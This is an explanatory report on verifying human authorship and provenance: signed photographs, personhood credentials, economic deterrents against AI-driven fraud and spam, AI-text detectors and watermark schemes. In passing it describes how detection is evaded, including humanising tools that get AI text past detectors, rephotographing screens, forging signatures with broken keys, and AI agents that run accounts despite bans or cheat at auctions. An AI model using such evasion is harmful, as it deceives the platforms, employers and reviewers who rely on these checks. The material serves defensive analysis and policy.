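To sign a photograph, the camera's software writes a statement containing a hash of the image and details such as the time and camera model. It then hashes the statement and uses a private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the statement and that the hash in the statement matches the image. If somebody has altered either, the check fails. Editing software can add its own signed statement, so the provenance record builds up a history.

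A public key is only a number, so the reader also needs to know whose it is. An organisation called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to, for instance, a particular manufacturer's camera. Another organisation may certify the authority's own key, and the chain ends at a root key that the reader's software already trusts. As with personhood credentials, the mathematics can only extend trust that a person or institution has already granted, in this case by choosing which root keys the software accepts.

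A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the details in it are true. A thief who copies the key from a camera can produce equally valid signatures, at least until the issuing authority withdraws the camera's certificate.

### Who composed the words

Suppose Maria has a model write an essay, pastes it into a file and signs it. The file's hash would be the same if she had written every word herself, because it depends only on the characters in the file. Her personhood credential shows only that the account holder is a person, not who wrote the essay.

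Combining the two tools narrows this gap only a little. Adler and colleagues suggest that a provenance record could carry a personhood credential, so that creators could vouch for their work without giving their names. They think this could be strong evidence that a human was involved in making the work, though that person might only have typed a prompt.

To prove more, a person or device has to observe the work while it is being made. A signing camera does this to some extent, because the same device records the light and signs the result. Adler and colleagues suggest that institutions may want to rely more on an image if there is proof that it came directly from a camera. But a person can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph the screen. The resulting record would accurately show which camera recorded the light, when it did so, and that nobody has altered the file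 since, but a viewer could still wrongly conclude that the event in the picture took place.

Camera makers can make it harder to pass off a photo of a screen as a photo of a real scene. Software can look for the faint grid of a display, but this only tests the content again, and it will become less reliable as screens improve. A depth sensor is more useful because it collects new evidence, and it can show that a supposed street scene was a flat surface half a metre away. But honest people also photograph flat things, such as documents, posters and paintings, so a newsroom could not reject every flat subject and would have to compare the depth data with what the picture is supposed to show.

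An application that signs a writer's keystroke history will also sign one produced by copying an essay from a second screen. Copying tends to involve fewer pauses and less rearranging than composing, but a model can also supply plausible false starts for the person to type. A supervised exam is more secure because the invigilator can see the whole desk.

Signatures are much better at protecting a known source. If a newspaper signs its photographs, readers can check that a picture came from the newspaper and that nobody changed it on the way. They still rely on the newspaper's reputation for the rest.

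### Lent, sold and coerced credentials

A personhood credential is reliable only while it stays linked to its holder, and holders may be willing to break that link. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit. Workers would verify many accounts and hand them over to AI systems.

A cap on accounts makes this more expensive. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts on a forum that allows one account per credential needs 10,000 credentials. If the forum accepts five issuers and every recruit has enrolled with all of them, 2,000 recruits are enough. That is still a lot of people to find and pay, and any of them might expose the campaign. A campaign that needs only 20 accounts does not have to recruit on this scale.

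Expiry dates and repeated checks work better against the theft of credentials than against their sale. A thief cannot easily renew a credential that requires the victim's face or passport, but a seller can renew it for the buyer and be paid again. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to stop people from transferring credentials, although cryptographers have designed some partial measures.

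Coercion is even harder to deal with, because an employer or a violent partner can make someone unlock a phone and verify an account, and the service receives the same proof as if the person had acted freely. Quick cancellation would help a victim who gets a moment alone, but it would also help people who want a new credential with a clean record, so the issuer faces the same trade-off as with lost phones.

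### Credentials for AI agents

Holders may also give an AI agent, a system that browses, writes and negotiates for them, control of an account. A service can forbid this, but it cannot tell from the credential whether a holder has handed over the account after sign-up. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that bans delegation and has to look for signs such as an account that is active at all hours. If the agent behaves exactly as its owner would, the site cannot enforce the ban by observing the account.

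Adler and colleagues see more promise in agents that disclose that they are AI. On a marketplace, an agent could carry proof that a real person stands behind it. If the agent cheated, the marketplace could suspend that person's ability to vouch for agents. The nullifier would also expose someone who sent several agents to the same auction, for example to make low offers under different names so that a later offer looked generous.

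The marketplace would still not know whom to sue, because the credential does not reveal the person's name. Suspension may deter a trader who wants to come back, but probably not someone planning a single large fraud. To deter that kind of fraud, a service needs a credential that names a responsible party.

### Power, exclusion and anonymity

An issuer decides who counts as a person for every service that relies on it. It might also secretly create credentials for people who do not exist, and services would have trouble noticing because each false credential would produce a valid proof. Large platforms would gain power too, because they could enforce even unfair rules more easily if people could not evade bans. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, published software, democratic oversight and a choice of issuers. The choice of issuers may help less than they hope, because each platform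 decides which ones to accept. If the largest platforms all accept the same two, people will in practice have to choose between those two.

The paper discloses a connection relevant to this objection. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that led the development of World ID, a credential system that scans irises. The paper does not endorse World ID or any other system.

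Requiring personhood credentials would mainly exclude people without documents, such as refugees, and people who find the technology difficult. Adler and colleagues reply that services can make the credentials optional and reserve them for extra features. They estimate that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and suggest that some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get.

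Adler and colleagues' own reasoning about agents suggests that a credential might not stay optional for long. They argue that when trustworthy people can easily prove that they stand behind their agents, others will treat a lack of proof as a bad sign. The same could happen to people without a credential, and the paper acknowledges that readers might discount the views of anyone who chose not to verify. A formally voluntary credential could then become necessary for anyone who wants to be heard.

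People who fear their government may stay silent even if the cryptography protects their anonymity, because they cannot check that it does. Adler and colleagues list this among the open questions. They also recognise that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look less believable. They expect institutions to demand identity documents if AI-driven deception gets bad enough, and their main defence is that credentials would expose users far less. That argument is persuasive for sites that would otherwise ask for a passport, but weaker for sites that currently ask for nothing, where a credential adds a hurdle without replacing a more intrusive check.

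### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

Adler and colleagues based their proposal on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as people offline or get past state-of-the-art cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards were designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies had expected to adopt them in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

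Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner and confirmed that it is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

Specialists disagree about which algorithms are at risk. Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency warned operators to check for several kinds of algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of today's signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a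 broader warning from Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, is affected.

The security of 256-bit elliptic curves matters for provenance records because C2PA's specification has allowed signatures that use them. If an attacker could work out a camera's private key from its public key, they could sign an AI-generated image as that camera. If they could work out a certificate authority's private key, they could certify cameras that never existed. The forged records would pass every check, and nothing in the file would show that they were forged.

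Adding a stronger signature to new cameras does not solve this on its own. Hurst explains that software stays exposed as long as it trusts an old root key, even if it also trusts the replacement, because a forger would use the old kind of signature. Platforms will eventually have to reject old signatures, and honest photographers whose cameras cannot switch algorithms will then lose their proof. Hurst advises equipment buyers to ask now whether changing the algorithm would mean replacing the hardware.

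Once quantum computers can forge today's signatures, a genuine signature from 2025 will look the same as a fake one with a false date. An archive can protect its signed photographs by adding a post-quantum signature and a reliable timestamp now, before that happens. These would later show that each file and its original signature existed before the signature could be forged.

Signature schemes based on newer mathematics are not necessarily secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system.

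Personhood credentials may be harder to repair than signed photographs. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan, which covers signatures and the exchange of encryption keys. A credential also needs zero-knowledge proofs, and many designs for those use pairing-based cryptography, which is related to elliptic curves and is on the list Valsorda examined. Issuers could turn to some alternatives that rely on hashes, but they cannot just swap one standard signature for another.

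Past users could also lose their privacy. In the design described earlier, anyone who could work out private keys from the issuer's list could calculate each holder's nullifier for every service. By comparing these with the services' stored records, they could link Maria's forum account to her dating profile, including everything she had posted years before. If the issuer had recorded which key was hers, they could add her name. New credentials would protect only her later accounts.

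## Economic models of fees, caps and liability

Someone with a personhood credential can still use a model to send 1,000 messages an hour. Fees, caps and penalties address this by raising the sender's costs. Economists studied such costs long before generative AI, partly to explain what employers learn from job applications and partly to find ways to reduce spam.

### Why effort used to carry information

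Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is, and weak applicants have reason to describe themselves as strong. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that employers can still learn from something costly that applicants choose to do, such as getting a degree, if it costs weaker applicants more. Economists call this costly signalling. The cost can be time or unpleasantness as well as money.

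In Spence's example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold gains a worker 1. If the threshold is 1.5 units, reaching it costs a weak worker 1.5 and a strong worker 0.75, so only strong workers get the education. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups.

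Suppose AI now cuts the cost of the signal to 0.11 per unit for weak workers and 0.10 for strong ones. The threshold must be above about 9.1 units to deter weak workers and below 10 to be worthwhile for strong ones. Strong workers must therefore spend at least 0.91 to gain 1, where before a little over 0.5 could have been enough. If the two costs become equal, no threshold works, because any that deters weak workers also deters strong ones. So a signal can become much cheaper and still be informative, as long as it remains clearly cheaper for strong workers than for weak ones.

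*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output that employers cannot tell from the workers' own. Employers can still learn everyone's ability, but when weaker workers buy AI output, stronger ones must submit more, so the strongest may work harder than they did before AI. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, the amount they submit no longer depends on their effort. A tax on AI use has mixed effects in this model, partly because it can push people who already overwork to work more.

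*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a second kind of evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI helps less and strong applicants keep a larger advantage. More testing can still leave employers knowing less, because the AI company may respond by redesigning and repricing its product for weaker applicants.

Studies of hiring suggest that AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak candidates' written applications without closing it. In the field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters most. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less qualified ones. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated a job market in which written applications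 carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Charging everyone the same fee does not make Spence's signal informative again. If AI makes the signal free for both groups and the employer adds a fee, everyone will pay 0.5 to gain 1, and no one will pay 1.5. A flat fee can separate senders only if they expect to gain different amounts from a message.

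### Cost per message

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to send messages at almost no cost, and one in 10,000 earns $50. Each message is then worth half a cent on average, so a fee of one cent per message makes the campaign unprofitable. If a better model helps the fraudster choose targets and one message in 1,000 succeeds, each message is worth five cents on average, leaving four after the fee.

The time needed to write a message used to deter senders as a much larger fee would. Ten minutes' work at $12 an hour costs $2, so nobody would write individual messages worth five cents each. AI removes most of that cost and may also raise the value of each message, so a fee that is high enough this year may be too low next year.

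Caps and liability can also be expressed as a cost per message. If a site caps each personhood credential at 100 messages and a fraudster can rent a credential for $20, the cap adds 20 cents to the cost of each message. If each message carries a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, the expected cost is $100 per message.

| Measure | Cost per message to the fraudster | Stops a campaign worth 0.5 cents a message? | Stops one worth 5 cents? | Cost to an honest person of 100 applications |
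|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-cent fee | 1 cent | Yes | No | $1 |
| Six-cent fee | 6 cents | Yes | Yes | $6 |
| Cap of 100, credential rented for $20 | 20 cents | Yes | Yes | No money, but no 101st application |
| 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty | $100 | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless punished by mistake |

The honest applicant uses their own credential, so the cap doesn't affect them until they reach it. A six-cent fee is also far less than the $200 worth of time they would have spent writing 100 applications by hand. The fee becomes a serious burden when fraud is more profitable. If each fraudulent message were worth $2, a fee high enough to stop the campaign would cost the honest applicant more than $200.

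Small fees also add up across a society. In their 2004 slides on email, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per message would cost about $91 billion a year.

A fee deters the senders who gain least from a message, and recipients don't always want to avoid those senders. A neighbourhood charity that gains a third of a cent from each copy of its newsletter would stop sending before a fraudster who makes five cents per message. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) shows in a formal model that a flat fee can drive out the more valuable kind of sender first.

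*The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) makes the same point about academic journals. A submission fee favours manuscripts whose authors value submitting most, and these are the best manuscripts only if authors of better work are also more eager to publish. Fourie found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charge such a fee, with a median of $143.

A fee at one journal may also just send authors to another. Fourie considers a ranking of five journals in which a rejected author may try the next one down. If every submission is rejected and half of the authors continue each time, a manuscript is submitted 1.94 times on average. If all of them continue, it is submitted five times. A fee at the top journal saves reviewers' time overall only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to one that uses fewer reviewers.

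Slow review can discourage submissions, as fees do, because an author who may submit a manuscript to only one journal at a time loses months with each rejection. A slow journal can therefore charge a smaller fee than a fast one for the same effect. But delay does little to stop someone with 1,000 machine-written manuscripts, who can send each to a different journal and wait for all the decisions at once.

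### Computational puzzles

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer must solve a puzzle before the recipient's software accepts an email. They chose computing time over a fee because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. A spammer cannot reuse a solution, because the puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, and solving many puzzles together saves no work.

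One of their puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime number, meaning that only remainders after division by the prime count. Finding the root takes about 1,000 multiplications for a prime of the length they suggest, but checking it takes one. Other puzzles have a secret shortcut, which a trusted authority could use to send approved bulk mail for a fee. Recipients could also exempt people they already know from solving a puzzle.

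These puzzles work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email, but it is difficult to make them hard enough. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that running a computer for spam cost about $1 a day, including hardware, electricity and internet connection. At that price, a puzzle has to take about seven minutes to add half a cent to each message, and 72 minutes to add five cents. An honest person sending 100 applications from an equally fast computer would need 12 hours of computing with the seven-minute puzzle and five days with the 72-minute one. Even with the best puzzle designs of the time, slow computers took about four times as long as fast ones.

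Laurie and Clayton did their own calculation using the prices spammers charged advertisers, which had once been as high as 0.1 cents per email. A spammer who also wanted a modest wage would need to take in about $2 per machine per day, or 2,000 emails at that price. A puzzle that takes 43 seconds per email limits a machine to 2,000 emails a day and so removes the profit.

Many spammers take control of other people's computers instead of paying for their own. If they controlled a million, limiting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. Laurie and Clayton compared both puzzles with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Based on daily totals, the shorter puzzle would have prevented 0.62% of legitimate senders from sending their usual email, and the longer one 1.56%. Based on hourly totals, the figures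 were 5% and 13%, since people often switch on a computer and send several emails at once.

In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen suggests imposing the puzzle only on suspected spam. This spares most honest senders but relies on a filter to identify the spam. If the filter examines the text, it will fail when fraudulent messages read like honest ones. Dwork and Naor's exemption for known correspondents avoids this weakness.

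### Refundable deposits

Loder and colleagues propose a deposit that costs unwanted senders more than welcome ones. A recipient announces an amount that strangers must deposit before the system delivers their first message. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money or return it. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

The expected cost of a message is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. Suppose the deposit is $1, and recipients keep it for 90% of fraudulent messages and 2% of honest applications. On average, fraudsters pay 90 cents per message and honest applicants pay 2 cents. This restores the difference in cost that Spence's signal depends on, and nobody has to know whether AI wrote the message.

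However, the recipient has to notice that a message is unwelcome. An employer who receives a polished letter may return the deposit and learn only at the interview that the applicant is unqualified. Employers could reduce this risk by holding deposits until after the interview, but honest applicants would wait longer to get their money back.

The honest person in this example would lose only $2 on average over 100 applications but might need $100 in cash to send them all at once. As Fourie observes of submission fees, a later refund does not help anyone who lacks the money today.

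Recipients also have a reason to keep every deposit. Loder and colleagues think several things would restrain them: returning the money can show interest in further contact, a reputation for fairness attracts better messages, and recipients may have to compete for senders. These pressures are weak when an employer has far more applicants than jobs. In the model, recipients may charge welcome senders more if those senders have a lot to gain, and some people may join the system just to collect deposits, which would be easy to do with a fake job advert.

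Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warns that hijacked computers, which are a problem for puzzles, may also make deposits unworkable. If malware can spend from the computer owner's account, the owner loses the deposits and the spammer pays nothing. According to the email-policy blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, the system would also cost billions of dollars to build and attract constant fraud.

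### Caps per person

A cap makes people choose which messages to send without charging for them. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, studies authors who can rank their own manuscripts. Suppose an author has ten manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a journal accepts only two submissions from each person. The author sends the best two, whose average quality is about 0.86. If AI helps the author produce ten more with the same spread of quality, the journal still receives two, and their average rises to about 0.93. Without a cap, it might receive all 20, with an average of 0.5.

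This depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best, but they don't need to know how good those papers are. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25%. But at another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

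Lawford also compares caps with fees that produce the same number of submissions. The fee does slightly better than the cap if all authors respond to it in the same way, with an average quality of 0.90 against 0.86, because authors with several excellent papers can pay to submit them all and those with none can stay out. But suppose the fee weighs twice as heavily on half the authors, perhaps because they have less money. To bring submissions down to an average of two per author, the journal must set the fee so high that this half submits nothing. The other half submits four papers each, and average quality falls to 0.80.

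A softer cap can let people submit any number of applications but mark only a few as preferred. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) studies this kind of cap in markets where applying costs almost nothing. The American medical residency application system uses such marks, called gold and silver signals, in some specialties. A mark is informative because an applicant who uses it on one application can't use it on another.

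All these caps assume that each person has only one allowance. Lawford points out that co-authors can take turns as the submitter if a journal counts only the person who uploads the paper. A cap also does nothing about a rise in the number of authors, or about authors who move to journals without caps.

The earlier figure of 20 cents per message also holds only if the fraudster uses the credential on one site and the cap does not reset. If the site resets its cap every day and the fraudster rents the credential for a month, the $20 covers 3,000 messages at about 0.7 cents each, and a campaign worth five cents a message becomes profitable again. Because sites cannot link a holder's pseudonyms, a fraudster can also use the same credential on 50 sites, each with a cap of 100, and send 5,000 messages at 0.4 cents each. At that price, even the campaign worth half a cent a message is profitable.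 A shared count across the sites would prevent this but would weaken the credential's privacy.

### Liability

Fees and caps apply to every message, while liability applies only to those that break a rule. The usual economic condition for deterrence is

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the offender has to pay, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the offence. A 1% chance of paying $10,000 outweighs any gain below $100.

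The same penalty deters fraud less if it applies once to a whole campaign than if it applies to each message. If a fraudster sends 100,000 messages and faces a single 1% chance of paying $10,000, the expected penalty is $100, or 0.1 cents per message. A campaign worth half a cent per message would go ahead. The expected penalty per message would fall further as campaigns grew, unless the penalty or the chance of paying it rose with the number of messages.

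The chance of having to pay also depends on what the law forbids. If the offence is failing to disclose the use of AI, somebody has to prove that AI wrote the message, and p may be close to zero when the content contains no evidence of it. If the offence is sending a false invoice, a victim can discover it by checking with the supplier. Liability for harm can therefore work without a way to recognise AI output, although somebody still has to notice the harm.

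The formula fails when nobody can trace the offender. If the chance of paying falls to one in a million, a $10,000 penalty adds an expected cost of only one cent per message. Loder and colleagues describe this problem with laws against spam, whose senders hid behind hijacked computers or operated from other countries. Tracing them was so difficult that one legal scholar proposed a bounty for finding them.

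In principle, a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of being caught, but only if the offender can pay it. Suppose someone with $500 in savings sends a million fraudulent messages that earn five cents each, then moves the $50,000 out of reach. Even if conviction is certain, a court can collect only $500, or 0.05 cents per message, whether the official penalty is $10,000 or $10 million.

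When a sender cannot pay for the harm they cause, lawmakers can hold someone with more money responsible, such as the company that hired the sender or provided the AI system, or they can require insurance. They can also use penalties other than money, such as prison, if they can find the offender. A deposit works even if the sender later has no money or cannot be found, because the sender pays it before delivery. But it must be large enough to cover the harm, and many honest people could not afford that.

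Large penalties can burden honest people too. If each truthful application carried a one in 100,000 chance of a mistaken $10,000 penalty, the expected cost of 100 applications would be $10, the same as under a ten-cent fee. Most applicants would pay nothing, but a few would face ruin. The threat is greatest for people and businesses with a known address and assets to lose, and small for an anonymous sender who has none.

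## Tests of detectors, watermarks and human judges

Fees, caps and liability for harm work even if nobody can recognise AI output. How much institutions need these measures depends on how well people and software can still recognise it, which varies by medium and changes sharply once somebody edits the output.

### Human judges

People who often use chatbots for writing are good at spotting chatbot prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five experienced chatbot users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI text had been paraphrased or "humanised". Annotators without that experience did about as well as guessing. A teacher's or editor's suspicion may therefore be strong evidence or almost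 none, depending on how much they use chatbots for writing. Few institutions can afford five expert readers per submission.

Untrained people do slightly better than chance at identifying AI-generated images and voices. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft found that 62% of about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were correct. Players did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI about 60% of the time. Listeners also judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, a mistake that telephone fraudsters can exploit.

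Judges may fail to tell a model from a person even after questioning both in a live conversation for five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time and then choose the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which had no such instruction, 21% of the time.

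All four tests used systems from 2025 or earlier. Image, voice and chat models have improved since, so untrained judges would probably do worse today.

### Detectors on unaltered text

Software is far more accurate than untrained readers when nobody has altered the AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that received only the text and a prompt, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one. By the inequality described earlier, the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in these collections must be about 0.97, where 0 would mean they were indistinguishable.

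One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, so this is not an independent test of Pangram, but other studies had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both classified all 400 correctly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by accuracy, with Pangram at 0.98 and GPTZero at 0.91. Originality.ai, another commercial tool, caught a larger share of AI text but also flagged more human text.

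A perfect score on 200 human texts is limited evidence that a detector is accurate. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1.5% would still make no errors on 200 texts about one time in 20, and it would flag 135 of the 9,000 human submissions in the earlier example. Larger samples of recent human writing are hard to find, because researchers can be sure that a person wrote a text mainly when it predates chatbots. Desai and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 news articles from late 2026 that Pangram had labelled human. It flagged 0.5% of them, and nobody knows which tool was right about those articles.

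So far, better models have also made better detectors, although Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improved. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 91% of the time. This trend could change if developers started training models to write like particular people, which they currently have little reason to do.

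The same ability threatens anonymity. Claude Fable 5.2 identified, from the text alone, who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also matched 69% of comments by very active Reddit users to their usernames. A personhood credential prevents different services from linking a holder's pseudonyms, but a model that recognises the holder's style can still link them. This works only for people whose writing is common in the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors, so a teacher could not use this method to check that a student wrote an essay.

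### Polished and disguised text

Detectors do much worse on text that both a person and a model have worked on. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on published abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. The researchers also ran AI rewrites through humanising software. Of the rewrites the detectors had flagged before, more than 96% then got past both tools.

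Suppose these rates held for the pile of 10,000 submissions, and 2,000 of the 9,000 human writers had used a model to polish their English. Pangram would flag between 1,280 and 1,600 of the polished texts, which is more than the 1,000 AI-written texts in the pile. If 300 of the AI texts had been through a humaniser, Pangram would catch at most 12 of them and about 680 of the other 700.

Many journals and conferences allow reviewers to use a model to polish a review but not to write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) shows why this rule is hard to enforce. Pangram and GPTZero both labelled a substantial share of polished human reviews as AI-generated, even when the researchers counted the label "mixed" as human. A journal that forbids all AI help might still find such flags useful.

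Some rules concern ideas more than wording. A student might take a plot or an argument from a model and write every sentence without help. Desai and colleagues tested stories that people had written this way. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A teacher who checked the same story with these three leading models could therefore get conflicting answers.

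### Disputed accusations

In May 2026, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation did not stand. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, because the newest models can now reliably judge whether AI wrote a text. But a model's average accuracy does little to protect a writer who cannot examine or answer the reasons for its verdict.

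Several students have taken such disputes to court. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an executive MBA student who denied using AI and sued Yale over a year-long suspension, and a PhD student whose expulsion from the University of Minnesota was upheld on appeal. It also cites *Harris v. Adams* (2024), in which the parents of a Massachusetts high-school student sued over his punishment for using AI on a history project. A federal judge denied them a preliminary injunction. A detector had flagged the work, but the school also had a revision history showing that he had spent unusually little time in the document, and the project cited books that do not exist. The revision history and the nonexistent books would have been just as strong as evidence if the prose had been indistinguishable from a student's.

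### How SynthID-Text and textGrain work

A watermark does not depend on a model's style, so it could in principle still work once post-hoc detectors fail. Google uses a method called SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces the method to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method as a tournament that the software runs each time the model chooses a token, meaning a word or part of a word. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" equal chances. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates at random, and it may draw the same word twice. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine whether each word scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties settled at random. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores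 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so it appears 75% of the time. After other text, the scores may be reversed, and "overcast" then appears 25% of the time. Over many sentences, the two words are still equally common.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores. About half the tokens in unmarked text score 1, but in marked text with choices like this one, 62.5% do. Two hundred such choices would contain about 125 ones instead of 100, and chance usually shifts the count by only about 7. If the model is 98% sure of one word, however, both draws are nearly always that word, and the share of ones rises only to 51%. That is about 102 ones in 200 choices, too few to distinguish from chance. Extra rounds strengthen the signal, but not by much where the model has almost no choice, as is often the case in code.

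OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. It also changes the odds between acceptable words, but only up to a limit. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, gave an example in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper, 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, in which the model is equally likely to write that the weather is warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%.

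A choice between two equally likely words has one bit of entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits. By shifting the odds from 50/50 to 70/30, the watermark therefore removes about 0.12 bits, and textGrain keeps this loss within a set limit. Some earlier watermarks removed the whole bit, so the key and the preceding words determined the next word, and someone who asked the same question twice could get very similar answers.

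*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding the textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union, where the law now requires marking. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

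### How much marked text the detectors catch

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 questions with the watermark and without it. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56–59% of those of 400 tokens. On answers to 364 programming problems, the detector's AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

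Other tests have produced much higher figures for prose.

| Test | Length in tokens | Marked text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 200 | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 400 | 56–59% |
| Rijo, reporting OpenAI's own test of textGrain on psychology texts | 200 | about 80% |
| Rijo, reporting OpenAI's own test of textGrain on psychology texts | 400 | about 95% |
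| Dao and colleagues, SynthID-Text with a simple detector | 1,000 | 98% |
| Dao and colleagues, their reconstruction of textGrain | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Length probably explains much, but not all, of the gap between the two academic studies. If every passage carried an equally strong signal per token, doubling the length from 200 to 400 tokens should have raised the catch rate in Nemecek and colleagues' study from 39% to about 72%. It rose much less, presumably because the model had few choices of wording in some answers, even long ones. Dao and colleagues also used text in which a watermark is easier to detect. They had a very small model continue the first 30 words of web pages. A small model doing this is usually less certain of the next word than a larger one answering a question, so the watermark can influence its choices more.

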